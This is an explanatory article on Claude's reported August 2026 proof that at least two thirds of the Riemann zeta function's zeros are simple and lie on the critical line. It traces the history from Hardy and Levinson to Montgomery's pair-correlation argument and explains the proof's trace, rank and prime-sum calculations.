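# Claude's August 2026 proof that two thirds of the Riemann zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line

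## What are the zeros of the zeta function, and what did Claude prove about them?

The Riemann zeta function is a function of complex numbers whose zeros, the points where its value is 0, encode how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single vertical line in the plane of complex numbers. This conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics and has carried a one-million-dollar prize since 2000. Mathematicians have proved it for a share of the zeros and have increased that share over the decades.

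On 10 August 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of its language model Claude had raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2% (*Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). A member of staff had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The attempt failed but produced the new bound, in a session in which Claude directed about sixty other copies of itself. Anthropic published Claude's paper along with a version of the proof in Lean (a programming language in which a computer checks every step) and a shorter note for experts by two Anthropic mathematicians. It added that it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, one of those two mathematicians, has since proved the hypothesis by other means, again with Claude. He announced the proof on 20 November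 2026, and Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed all his computer checks.

### From the primes to the zeros

For a real number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2, for example, the terms 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 1.645. No primes are visible here. But Leonhard Euler, who studied the sum in the 1730s, proved that it equals a product with one bracket for each prime:

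ζ(s) = (1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + 1/8ˢ + …) × (1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/9ˢ + …) × (1 + 1/5ˢ + 1/25ˢ + …) × …

Multiplying this out means taking one term from each bracket in every possible way. The term 1/12ˢ comes from multiplying 1/4ˢ from the bracket for 2, 1/3ˢ from the bracket for 3, and 1 from every other bracket. It appears only once because 12 splits into primes in only one way. The same is true of every other whole number, so the product equals the sum. Anything learned about ζ is therefore indirect information about the primes.

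Riemann let s be a complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. We can plot this number as a point in a plane, with the real part a as its horizontal position and the imaginary part b as its height. The original sum converges, meaning that it approaches a finite value, only when the real part is greater than 1. Extending ζ(s) further requires another formula that agrees with the sum wherever both are defined. The alternating sum 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + … equals (1 − 2¹⁻ˢ) × ζ(s) and converges whenever the real part is positive. Dividing it by 1 − 2¹⁻ˢ therefore gives ζ(s) there too, though the points where this factor is 0 need separate care. For the rest of the plane, Riemann used the functional equation, which links ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s). Together, these formulas define ζ(s) at every complex number except 1.

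This extended function is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and every other negative even number. These zeros are called trivial because they follow directly from the functional equation. All the others, the nontrivial zeros, have a real part strictly between 0 and 1. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, lists the lowest of them at heights 14.13, 21.02 and 25.01. All three have real part 1/2, and each has a mirror image the same distance below the horizontal axis. The vertical line of points with real part 1/2 is the critical line, and the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that every nontrivial zero lies on it. Mathematicians usually call the nontrivial zeros "the zeros".

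Riemann called the idea "sehr wahrscheinlich" (very probable) in an eight-page memoir on counting primes, but left the proof aside because he did not need it for his immediate purpose, according to *More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function* (Claude, 2026), the paper that Anthropic released with its announcement.

Riemann needed a formula that calculates the number of primes from the zeros. It starts from a smooth estimate of how many primes there are up to a number x, then adds one main correction for each zero. Each correction behaves like a wave as x increases. The zero's height determines how fast the wave oscillates, and its real part β determines how fast the swings grow, roughly like x to the power β. Using more zeros captures finer detail in the prime count. If every zero has real part 1/2, all the swings grow roughly like the square root of x, which is the least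 irregularity the primes could have. A zero with real part 0.7 would add a wave growing roughly like x to the power 0.7, and for large enough x that wave would be much larger than any wave from a zero on the critical line.

### Counting the zeros

There are infinitely many zeros, so "two thirds of the zeros" needs a definition. The usual one is to count only the zeros with height between 0 and some limit T, work out what share of those lie on the line, and then let T grow without limit. Mathematicians write N(T) for the total count up to height T. A formula that Riemann stated, and that Hans von Mangoldt later proved, gives a close approximation:

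N(T) ≈ (T/2π) × log(T/2πe)

Here log is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. At T = 100 the formula gives 28.1, and the true count is 29. The table compares the counts listed by MathWorld with the formula's values, and gives the average gap between neighbouring zeros near each height.

| Height T | Zeros up to T | Formula | Average gap near T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 28 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 649 | 648 | 1.24 |
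| 10,000 | 10,142 | 10,142 | 0.85 |
| 100,000 | 138,069 | 138,068 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,747,146 | 1,747,145 | 0.52 |

So the zeros crowd together as one goes up, though slowly.

A computer cannot establish what proportion of the zeros lie on the critical line by checking them individually, because there are infinitely many. LMFDB, a public database of number-theoretic objects, holds the first 103,800,788,359 zeros above the real axis, and every one of them has real part 1/2. If all the later zeros were off the line, the proportion on the line would still tend to 0, so a theorem about the proportion has to cover heights that no computation will reach.

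Two further complications affect the count. The first is multiplicity. The polynomial (x − 3)²(x − 5) is 0 only at 3 and 5, but the factor (x − 3) occurs twice, so 3 is a zero of multiplicity 2. A zero of multiplicity 1, like 5, is called simple. The polynomial has three zeros counted with multiplicity, but only two distinct zeros. N(T) counts the zeta function's zeros with multiplicity. Nobody has found one that is not simple, and most mathematicians expect that they are all simple. The Riemann hypothesis does not settle this, since it concerns only where the zeros are.

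The other complication is a symmetry. By the functional equation, if ζ is 0 at a point ρ in the strip between 0 and 1, then it is also 0 at 1 − ρ. It is also 0 at the reflection of ρ in the horizontal axis. Together, these facts mean that a zero with real part β and height t has a partner with real part 1 − β, at the same height and of the same multiplicity. For example, a zero at 0.7 + ti would come with another at 0.3 + ti. A zero on the critical line is its own partner because its real part is 1/2, while any zeros off the line come in pairs, one on each side.

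### The August theorem

Alpöge and Furman (2026), in *More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function*, a rewritten version of Claude's paper dated 21 August, give the result as follows. Choose any margin ε greater than 0, as small as you like. Then there is a height T₀ such that, for every T above T₀:

- at least (2/3 − ε) × N(T) of the zeros up to height T are simple and lie on the critical line;
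- there are at least (5/6 − ε) × N(T) distinct zeros up to height T, on the line or off it.

The theorem is unconditional, meaning that its proof doesn't assume the Riemann hypothesis or any other unproved statement. This was important because much of what mathematicians knew about simple zeros in August 2026 depended on assuming the Riemann hypothesis. The proof establishes both bounds for the zeros between T and 2T, then adds up such ranges to get the count from 0. The two thirds therefore can't result from a high proportion among the lower zeros making up for a low proportion among the higher ones. Both bounds also hold for the primitive Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function that encode how primes are distributed among classes such as those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

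The method gives slightly better constants than 2/3 and 5/6. The proof uses an adjustable function called the window, and the simplest choice is a flat one. Replacing the flat window with a suitable piece of a cosine curve improves 2/3 to 0.6725 and 5/6 to 0.8362. The 67.2% in the announcement is 0.6725 with the last digit cut off. It refers to zeros that are both simple and on the line, so the same bound holds when zeros on the line of any multiplicity are counted.

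The bound on distinct zeros does not follow from the bound on simple zeros. Among 900 zeros counted with multiplicity, 600 might be simple. If the other 300 consist of 150 double zeros, there are 750 distinct zeros, which is exactly five sixths of the total. If they consist of 100 triple zeros, there are 700 distinct zeros, or seven ninths. The bound on simple zeros allows both cases, but the bound on distinct zeros rules out the triple zeros, at least as a pattern that continues for ever.

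### What "at least two thirds" means

A lower bound on a proportion is a value that the true proportion cannot fall below. It can be proved without examining individual cases. Suppose 100 guests occupy all 90 rooms of a hotel. If one guest goes in each room, 10 are left over. Those 10 can join at most 10 of the guests who were alone, so at least 80 guests have a room to themselves. The argument does not identify which guests are alone, and the true number can be as high as 89 if all 10 extra guests share the same room.

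The August theorem likewise does not identify which zeros are on the line, because it comes from totals taken over all the zeros in a range. It allowed any proportion from 67.25% to 100%, so Claude had not shown that the other third was off the line. Alpöge and Furman describe those zeros as "merely not reached by the certificate", where the certificate is the inequality that proves the bound. Most number theorists expected the true figure to be 100%, and the November proof has confirmed it.

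Claude also states the theorems for T growing without limit, because the margin ε shrinks slowly, roughly in proportion to log log T / log T. This ratio is about 0.12 when T is a trillion and still 0.024 when T is 10^100. For the heights that computers have searched, direct calculations have always been far more informative.

### Why 100% would not have been enough

Proving that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would not prove the Riemann hypothesis, because a proportion of 100% allows exceptions, even infinitely many of them. So 67.2% doesn't measure how close the hypothesis is to being proved.

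The square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on show how this can happen. Up to 100 there are 10 squares, which is 10% of the whole numbers. Up to a million there are 1,000, or 0.1%, and up to a trillion there are a million, or 0.0001%. The share tends to zero, so in the sense of a limiting proportion, 100% of whole numbers are not squares, even though there are infinitely many squares.

Even a proof that 100% of the zeros were on the critical line would have left room for infinitely many off-line pairs, as long as their number grew more slowly than N(T). The Riemann hypothesis allows no exceptions, so a single off-line pair would refute it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that a bound of 100% would not have earned Claude the million dollars.

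The difference matters for the primes. How irregular they eventually become depends on the wave whose swings grow fastest, and a single zero can produce that wave. A theorem about typical zeros doesn't rule out a rare zero whose wave grows faster than the rest.

The August proof could not have closed this gap even if it had raised the proportion from two thirds to 100%. Alpöge and Furman explain that the proof starts from averages over all the zeros, and moving a vanishing share of the zeros off the line would not change those averages in the limit.

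## How far had mathematicians got, and what was in the way?

Two lines of research lay behind the August proof, and they were largely separate for most of their history. The first tried to prove, without relying on unproved assumptions, that a large proportion of the zeros lie on the critical line. By 2020 the proven proportion had reached 41.7%, less than one percentage point above its 1989 value. The second began in 1973, when Hugh Montgomery proved that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple if the Riemann hypothesis is true. This result seemed useless for counting zeros on the line, because the hypothesis already puts every zero there. Between 2022 and early 2026, a few number theorists found that most of Montgomery's argument works without the hypothesis, and that repairing the one remaining step would also prove that two thirds of the zeros lie on the line.

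### Sign changes

G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the critical line. On that line ζ takes complex values, which can go around 0 without reaching it. Hardy therefore worked with a real-valued function Z(t) that has the same absolute value as ζ at 1/2 + ti. If Z is positive at one value of t and negative at another, it must be 0 somewhere in between, so every sign change of Z means that ζ has a zero on the line.

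Pearce-Crump (2026) explains Hardy's argument in *Optimising Selberg's method for critical zeros*. To show that Z changes sign, Hardy compared the average of Z over the heights from T to 2T with the average of its absolute value. The first is small because Z oscillates, but the second is not. If Z kept one sign, the two averages would have the same size, so Z must change sign. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood later made the same comparison on about T short intervals and found at least a fixed multiple of T zeros on the line. But N(T) grows like T log T, so the share of zeros they found tends to zero as T grows.

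The comparison is very inefficient because its lower bound for the absolute value of Z comes from the average of Z², which is dominated by rare, very large values of Z. In 1942 Atle Selberg multiplied Z by the squared absolute value of a mollifier, an auxiliary function chosen to damp those peaks. This factor is never negative, so it creates no false sign changes. He could then prove a number of sign changes that grew like T log T, which showed for the first time that a positive proportion of the zeros lies on the line.

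In his 1947 Oxford dissertation, S.-H. Min calculated the proportion of zeros that the method shows to be on the critical line as about one in 14 million. Pearce-Crump has since optimised the method and reached 6.78%, the highest proportion anyone has obtained with it.

### How a mollifier yields a proportion

Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that more than one third of the zeros lie on the line, and he did it without sign changes. He took a combination of ζ and its derivative, such as

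V(s) = ζ(s) + ζ′(s)/log T

and counted the zeros of V in a region whose edge runs just to the left of the critical line, at real part 1/2 − R/log T. The constant R is free to choose. Every off-line pair of ζ adds to this count, so an upper bound on the count limits how many zeros can be off the line. The rest must be on it.

The count depends on the average of log|V| along the edge. That average is hard to calculate, but an average of squares is within reach, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Pratt, Robles and colleagues (2018), in *More than five-twelfths of the zeros of ζ*, give the resulting inequality in the form that Brian Conrey derived:

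proportion on the line ≥ 1 − (log M)/R

Here M is the average of |V(s)ψ(s)|² along the edge, ψ is the mollifier, and a small error disappears as T grows.

With R = 1.3, for example, an M of 2.38 gives a lower bound of one third, 2.13 gives five twelfths, and 100% would require M = 1. If M is 3.67, the bound is 0 and the inequality is useless, and if M is larger, the bound is negative. Pratt and colleagues call Levinson's method a gamble for this reason, whereas a count of sign changes can never be negative.

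Without a mollifier, M would grow like log T and the bound would be negative at large heights. The natural remedy is to multiply by something close to 1/ζ, so that the product stays near 1. Turning Euler's product upside down gives a series for it:

1/ζ(s) = (1 − 1/2ˢ)(1 − 1/3ˢ)(1 − 1/5ˢ)… = 1 − 1/2ˢ − 1/3ˢ − 1/5ˢ + 1/6ˢ − 1/7ˢ + 1/10ˢ − …

This series does not converge at the edge where Levinson needed it, so he stopped at n = T^θ and multiplied each term by a factor that falls gradually to 0 at the cut-off. The exponent θ is the mollifier's length, and Levinson's was just under 1/2. His proof took fifty pages and at one point involved 24 simultaneous cancellations. Young later shortened it to eight pages.

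### Why the record hardly moved after 1989

| Year | Proved by | Proportion on the line, more than | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Levinson | 1/3 | mollifier of length 1/2 |
| 1989 | Conrey | 0.4088 | length 4/7 |
| 2011 | Bui, Conrey and Young | 0.4105 | a second piece added to the mollifier |
| 2012 | Feng | 0.4107 | a different second piece |
| 2020 | Pratt and colleagues | 0.417293 | a mollifier for the whole of V |

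A longer mollifier contains more of the series for 1/ζ and can bring M closer to 1, but M is hard to calculate. Expanding the square produces many oscillating terms, and the calculation succeeds only if these nearly cancel. Classical estimates show that they do for lengths up to 1/2. Past 1/2, the proof needs estimates for Kloosterman sums, which are finite sums of complex numbers of absolute value 1 that arise from arithmetic with remainders.

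Balasubramanian, Conrey and Heath-Brown used a bound for such sums to reach length 9/17, about 0.53. Conrey then reached 4/7, about 0.57, using stronger results by Deshouillers and Iwaniec. His best lower bound for the proportion of zeros on the line had been 0.36581 at length 1/2, so the modest increase in length came with a gain of more than four percentage points.

In the 31 years after Conrey's result, mathematicians raised the proportion by 0.85 of a percentage point. They worked mostly on the mollifier, adding pieces with other coefficients to Conrey's. These pieces helped only a little and made the calculation much harder. The full list of terms in M for Pratt and colleagues' mollifier is too complicated to write out, let alone optimise.

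Even the length of an added piece could be hard to justify. Feng at first gave his piece length 4/7, then reduced it to 1/2 and announced 0.4128. Other mathematicians found a gap in his argument. Without further work, it supported only length 3/7 and the 0.4107 in the table. Pratt and Robles later did that work, using new estimates for Kloosterman sums, and confirmed 0.4128.

A large improvement by this route needed mollifiers much longer than 4/7, and nobody knew how to handle them. An argument by Farmer had led number theorists to suspect that lengths close to 1 might be enough to show that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line. Bettin and Gonek proved that control over mollifiers of unlimited length would imply the Riemann hypothesis.

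### What were the records in August 2026?

The 41.6% in Anthropic's announcement is 5/12, truncated. Alpöge and Furman also give 5/12 as the previous record for zeros that are both simple and on the line, citing Pratt and colleagues, but this is a mistake. Pratt and colleagues proved that at least 41.7293% of zeros are on the line, counting zeros of any multiplicity, but only 40.7511% are both simple and on the line. Lamzouri's *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026) and Knausgård's *More than 83.9% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026) both distinguish the two. The August proof therefore raised the figure for simple zeros on the line from 40.75% to 67.25%.

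Sources also disagree about the previous record for distinct zeros. Alpöge and Furman give it as 66.03%, which Wu proved in *Distinct zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2012), improving on Farmer's 63.9% from 1995. Lamzouri and Knausgård both credit a higher value, more than 70%, to Theorem 5 of Ki and Lee's *Zeros of the derivatives of the Riemann zeta-function* (2012). That paper's title and abstract don't mention distinct zeros, which may be why Alpöge and Furman overlooked it. The August bound of 83.6% therefore improved the record by about 13 points, rather than the 17 implied by Wu's figure.

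### Montgomery's argument for simple zeros

Before 1973 nobody could prove that infinitely many zeros are simple, even assuming the Riemann hypothesis. That year Montgomery assumed it and proved that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple. *Zeta Zeros on the Critical Line* (Goldston and Suriajaya, 2025) sets out his proof in a few lines.

It starts from an inequality about whole numbers. If m = 1, then 2 − m is 1. If m is 2 or more, then 2 − m is 0 or negative. Now go through the zeros up to height T, counted with multiplicity, and add up 2 − m, where m is the multiplicity of the zero in question. Only simple zeros contribute anything positive, and each contributes 1. Hence

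number of simple zeros ≥ 2N(T) − Σm

A zero of multiplicity m appears m times in the sum Σm and adds m each time, so it contributes m² in total, which is 4 for a double zero.

In the earlier example of 900 zeros, made up of 600 simple ones and 150 double ones, Σm is 600 + 150 × 4 = 1,200. The inequality then gives 1,800 − 1,200 = 600, the exact number of simple zeros. In general, an upper bound on Σm limits how many multiple zeros there can be.

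Montgomery found such a bound by looking at pairs. A zero of multiplicity m gives m² ordered pairs in which both members sit at the same point, so Σm is the number of ordered pairs of zeros that coincide. Under the Riemann hypothesis, two zeros coincide exactly when they have the same height. Montgomery gave every ordered pair a weight that depends on the difference u between their heights, measured in average gaps:

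w(u) = (sin πu / πu)²

The weight is 1 when u = 0, about 0.41 at half a gap, 0 at a full gap and 0.045 at one and a half gaps. It is never negative for real u. The coinciding pairs therefore contribute Σm to the weighted total, and all the other pairs contribute 0 or more. Dropping the other pairs leaves

Σm ≤ weighted total over all pairs

Montgomery could calculate the weighted total, and for large T it is close to 4/3 × N(T). The proportion of simple zeros is therefore at least 2 − 4/3 = 2/3.

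### Where the 4/3 comes from

The weighted total can be rewritten as an integral over a parameter α between 0 and 1:

2 ∫ (1 − α) × |Σ T^(iαγ)|² dα

The inner sum adds one wave for each zero, whose height is γ, much like the waves in Riemann's formula for the number of primes, evaluated at x = T^α. The explicit formula, the general form of Riemann's link between zeros and primes, converts this into a sum over primes and their powers. When one squares that sum and averages over heights, the products of two different prime powers oscillate and nearly cancel. This leaves the products of each prime power with itself, which are easy to add up.

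The result has two parts. The average density of the zeros contributes 1, all of it from values of α very close to 0. The primes contribute an amount proportional to α, which after weighting comes to

2 ∫ α(1 − α) dα = 1/3

Together they make 4/3.

If the zeros were scattered at random with the same density, pairs at different heights would contribute about N(T) to the weighted total. That would bring the total to 2N(T), and Montgomery's inequality would prove nothing. The actual contribution from these pairs is only a third of N(T) if the zeros are all simple, because close pairs are much rarer than they would be at random.

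Mathematicians can control the cancellation between different prime powers only for α up to 1. They can't use weights that involve larger α without knowing how often primes occur at given distances from one another. Montgomery and Taylor found a better weight within this restriction, which improved 2/3 to 0.6725. Their weight corresponds to the cosine window that gives the same constant in the August proof.

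Later authors obtained higher bounds, still assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Chirre, Gonçalves and de Laat reached 0.6792 in 2020. Conrey, Ghosh and Gonek had already used a different method to obtain 19/27, about 0.704, with an extra hypothesis that Bui and Heath-Brown removed in 2013. The November proof has made all these bounds unconditional.

### The step that needs the Riemann hypothesis

Montgomery dropped the pairs of zeros at different heights because their weights are not negative. This is true when both zeros are on the critical line, since u is then real. If one of them is off the line, their real parts may also differ, which makes u complex.

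The formula for w still makes sense at complex u, but its values can be negative. If two zeros are two average gaps apart in height and their real parts differ by one average gap, the real part of w is −1.62. The imaginary parts cancel over the whole set of zeros because the set is symmetric. Terms like this could offset a large part of Σm, so a total of 4/3 × N(T) would no longer prove that Σm is small. The terms can also be very large. For zeros with real parts 0.7 and 0.3, the numerator of w is roughly T to the power 0.4 in size.

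Lamzouri explains why no other weight would avoid the problem. Without information about where the zeros are, the weight's real part would have to be at least 0 at every complex number. But a weight K of this kind must also be differentiable everywhere, and e to the power −K would then be differentiable everywhere and never exceed 1 in absolute value. By Liouville's theorem, a function that is differentiable everywhere and bounded is constant, so K would be constant too. A constant weight counts all pairs equally and so gives no information about which ones coincide.

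### The prime side without the hypothesis

The calculation of 4/3, by contrast, does not need the Riemann hypothesis, as Aryan proved in 2022 for the weight w. He then deduced that two thirds of the zeros are simple if a zero-density hypothesis holds. This hypothesis limits how many zeros lie away from the line, and it is unproved but weaker than the Riemann hypothesis.

Baluyot, Goldston and colleagues (2023), in *An unconditional Montgomery Theorem for Pair Correlation of Zeros*, extended this to Montgomery's full theorem, from which one can calculate the total for a family of weights. *Zeta Zeros in a Narrow Vertical Box* (2026), by Daniel Goldston and Ade Irma Suriajaya, describes their proof as Montgomery's 1973 proof with minor modifications to keep track of the real parts of the zeros.

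To get a result about simple zeros, Baluyot and colleagues still had to deal with the negative terms, which they did by assuming that no zeros were far from the line. They showed that if all the zeros with heights between T^(3/8) and T lie within 1/(2 log T) of the line, about 8% of the average gap between zeros, then at least 61.7% of them are simple. The result does not establish whether any of these zeros are on the line.

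*Pair Correlation of Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function I* (2025), by the same four authors, makes that connection and corrects the proof of their earlier theorem. It assumes that the zeros between T and 2T lie in a still narrower box, within 0.3185/(2 log T) of the line. At T = 10¹² this means real parts between about 0.494 and 0.506. From this assumption it deduces that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple and exactly on the line. The proof uses a weight, due to Tsang, whose real part is positive throughout a strip around the real numbers. In units of the average gap, the box fits inside that strip, so no pair contributes a negative amount. Assuming an even narrower box, with 0.001 in place of 0.3185, raises the proportion to at least 0.6725.

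Why should a method for counting multiple zeros detect zeros off the line? Kannan Soundararajan suggested a simple way to see it. For each zero, let H be the number of zeros at the same height, counted with multiplicity. A multiple zero has H of at least 2. So does a zero off the line, because its partner on the other side is at the same height. H can equal 1 only for a simple zero on the critical line, and Montgomery's inequality with H in place of m becomes

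number of simple zeros on the line ≥ 2N(T) − ΣH

ΣH is the number of ordered pairs of zeros at equal heights. In the example of 900 zeros, replacing any of the 150 double zeros with an off-line pair would leave ΣH at 1,200. If ΣH is at most C × N(T) for some C below 2, the proportion of zeros that are simple and on the line is at least 2 − C. Montgomery's value of 4/3 for C would again give two thirds.

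If the Riemann hypothesis is true, H and m are the same number, so anyone who assumed it had no reason to distinguish them. Goldston and Suriajaya write that "for 50 years it never seemed to occur to anyone", including Goldston himself, to think seriously about the proof without the hypothesis. They say they spent almost two years proving Montgomery's inequality under weaker conditions before they saw what it implied about the critical line.

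A much stronger conclusion follows from Montgomery's pair correlation conjecture, which predicts how often two zeros occur at any given distance in height. Goldston, Lee, Schettler and Suriajaya proved in 2025 that the conjecture would bring C down to 1, which would make 100% of the zeros simple and place them on the line. Their proof does not assume the Riemann hypothesis either, but the conjecture had not been proved.

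By the spring of 2026, number theorists had an unconditional value for the weighted total, and they knew that two thirds of the zeros would be simple and on the line if they could discard the pairs at different heights. The only known reason for discarding them was that each term was non-negative, which fails for zeros far from the line. Goldston and Suriajaya had asked in print what would follow if one could remove the Riemann hypothesis from Montgomery's proof.

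### Bombieri's remark on negative directions

A further ingredient came from outside this work. Weil's form is a quadratic form that assigns a number to each test function f, and the explicit formula allows one to compute that number either from the zeros or from the primes. On the side of the zeros, a simple zero on the critical line contributes |A|², where A is a value of the Fourier transform of f. This is never negative. An off-line pair of simple zeros involves two such values, A and B, and contributes

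½|A + B|² − ½|A − B|²

It supplies one square with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, called a positive direction and a negative direction of the quadratic form. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when Weil's form is never negative.

In 2000 Enrico Bombieri studied the form restricted to finitely many test functions. According to Alpöge and Furman, he observed that the number of negative directions then equals the number of off-line pairs that the restricted form detects. These off-line pairs can therefore be counted without examining the sign of the term for each pair of zeros. Alpöge and Furman know of no earlier work that combined the number of positive directions with Montgomery's total over pairs. The August proof combines them, and so does not need every term to be non-negative.

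## How does the proof reach two thirds?

The August proof turns Weil's form into a matrix, a square table of numbers, with about one row for each zero between heights T and 2T. The explicit formula gives two ways to calculate this matrix, one from the zeros and one from the primes. The first limits how many positive directions the matrix can have, and the second gives the sum of the squares of its entries. Multiple zeros and off-line pairs both increase that sum, and its value from the primes is too small for them to make up more than a third of the zeros.

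From here on, N is the number of zeros between T and 2T, counted with multiplicity. The equations below hold up to errors that become negligible compared with N as T grows.

### Trace, rank and eigenvalues

Every matrix in the proof is symmetric, meaning that the entry in row k and column l equals the entry in row l and column k. A small example has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). It corresponds to the quadratic form

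x² + 4xy + y²

The diagonal entries multiply x² and y², and the two 2s together give 4xy. The same expression can also take the form

3 × (x + y)²/2 − 1 × (x − y)²/2

The coefficients 3 and −1 are the eigenvalues of the matrix. The form is positive when x = y, because only the term with the 3 remains, and negative when x = −y, because only the term with the −1 remains. The matrix therefore has one positive direction and one negative direction. Any symmetric matrix with d rows has d eigenvalues, some of which may repeat or be 0.

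The proof uses three quantities:

- The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, and it equals the sum of the eigenvalues. In the example, 1 + 1 = 3 − 1 = 2.
- The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. In the example, 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 + 1 = 10.
- The rank is the number of eigenvalues that are not 0. In the example it is 2.

The trace and the sum of squares are easy to calculate from the entries, without finding any eigenvalues. The goal is a lower bound on the rank of one part of the matrix. That rank is at most the number of simple zeros on the critical line, so a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the number of such zeros. Below, tr G stands for the trace of a matrix G and ‖G‖² for the sum of its squared entries.

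### Building the matrix G

Claude applied Weil's form to a finite family of test functions, all made from one window. The flat window equals 1 on an interval of length L = log(T/2π) and 0 outside it, with slightly smoothed ends. Multiplying the window by a wave of frequency τ moves the peak of its Fourier transform to height τ. The peak is about as wide as the average gap between zeros near T, which is 2π/L.

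Claude spaced these peaks 2π/L apart, from height T to height 2T. This takes about LT/2π copies of the window, which is close to N. For T = 2,000 there are 1,834 copies and about 1,957 zeros, and the ratio approaches 1 as T grows.

The entry of G in row k and column l is the value of Weil's form for copies k and l. It can be calculated from the zeros by multiplying the values of peaks k and l at each zero and adding up the products. The explicit formula turns this sum into an integral involving only the primes and prime powers up to T/2π.

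In the first version of the paper, which Alpöge and Furman later rewrote, Claude tested this at heights from 600 to 1,200. The matrix for this range has 436 rows, and the prime side needs only prime powers up to 95. Claude also computed the matrix from a list of known zeros, and the two results differed by about one part in 100 million.

### What each zero adds to G

For each zero, write down the values of all the peaks at that zero. This gives a list of numbers v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, one for each row of G. A simple zero then adds v_k × v_l to the entry in row k and column l. As a quadratic form in variables c₁, c₂, c₃, …, its contribution is a single square:

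(v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + v₃c₃ + …)²

If the zero is on the critical line, all the v's are real, so the square is never negative. The contribution has rank one, and its only nonzero eigenvalue is positive.

Because the peaks are exactly 2π/L apart, the sum v₁² + v₂² + v₃² + … has the same value for every zero, apart from small errors near the two ends of the range. Claude scaled G so that this value is 1. A simple zero on the line then contributes the eigenvalue 1, and a double zero contributes a single eigenvalue of 2.

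For a zero off the line, the v's are complex. Write the list as a + ib, where a and b are lists of real numbers. The zero's partner on the other side of the line has the list a − ib. When one adds the two squares, the imaginary parts cancel and leave

2(a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …)² − 2(b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + …)²

These two squares are the pair's positive and negative directions.

The rule about the sum of the v² also holds at complex points. It implies that the two squares point in perpendicular directions and that the pair's eigenvalues are

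2 + 2q and −2q

where q is the sum of the b² and is never negative. Close to the line q is almost 0, and the pair is nearly indistinguishable from a double zero. At q = 1/2 the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, as in the small matrix above. For a pair with real parts 0.7 and 0.3, q grows roughly like T to the power 0.2. But the trace of the pair is always 2.

Every zero therefore adds 1 to the trace, whether it is on the line or off it, and

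tr G = N

The contributions of different zeros overlap, because a peak is not exactly 0 at neighbouring zeros, so the eigenvalues of G are not just 1s, 2s and pairs like 3 and −1. The number of positive eigenvalues is still limited, however. Suppose a quadratic form is a sum of b squares with plus signs and any number of squares with minus signs. Setting all b positive squares to 0 gives b linear equations, which have a nonzero solution in any space with b + 1 dimensions. At that solution, the form is 0 or negative. The form therefore can't be positive throughout a space of more than b dimensions, so it has at most b positive eigenvalues.

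This argument is a case of Sylvester's law of inertia. It works no matter how far the off-line zeros are from the line or how much their contributions overlap. It depends only on the number of squares, so it does not require Montgomery's non-negative terms.

Zeros outside the range from T to 2T also contribute a little to G. If such a zero is off the line, the peaks' values there can be larger by a factor of up to about T to the power 1/4. The smoothed ends of the window compensate for this by making the peaks fall off like one over the square of the distance. Zeros more than √T outside the range add a negligible amount in total, and the number of outside zeros within √T of it is a vanishing share of N. With sharp ends, the peaks would fall off only like one over the distance, and Alpöge and Furman note that their estimate would then fail.

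### What the primes say about the size of G

To find ‖G‖², the proof ignores the zeros and uses the explicit formula. This replaces the sum over zeros by an integral over heights τ, in which the density of the zeros is

L/2π − (1/π) × Σ Λ(n)/√n × cos(τ log n)

plus some terms that turn out to be negligible. The first part is the average number of zeros per unit of height. The sum runs over the prime powers n up to T/2π, and Λ(n) is log p when n is a power of the prime p. Each prime power thus adds one wave to the average density.

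If there were no waves, G would be the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else, because copies of a flat window at this spacing are orthogonal. This matrix has about N rows, so the squares of its entries add up to about N, which gives the 1 in 4/3 = 1 + 1/3.

The waves add a second matrix D, so G is approximately the identity plus D. The trace of D is negligible, and so ‖G‖² is N + ‖D‖². Once the products of different prime powers have cancelled, what remains is

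‖D‖² = (T/πL²) × Σ Λ(n)²/n × (L − log n)

The factor L − log n is the length of the overlap between the window and a copy of it moved by log n. To evaluate the sum, let y = log n. About one number in y is prime near n, and each prime there has Λ(n)² = y². The sum therefore becomes an integral:

∫ y(L − y) dy from 0 to L = L³/6

This makes ‖D‖² equal to TL/6π. Since N is TL/2π, the primes contribute exactly N/3, and

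‖G‖² = 4/3 × N

This is the same calculation as Montgomery's weighted total over pairs of zeros, up to the choice of smoothing. In matrix terms, the eigenvalues of G have average 1 and variance 1/3.

### Why prime powers up to T are enough

The length of the window determines which prime powers appear. A window of length L overlaps with a copy of itself only if the copy is shifted by less than L. Prime powers n with log n greater than L therefore drop out, leaving only those up to T/2π.

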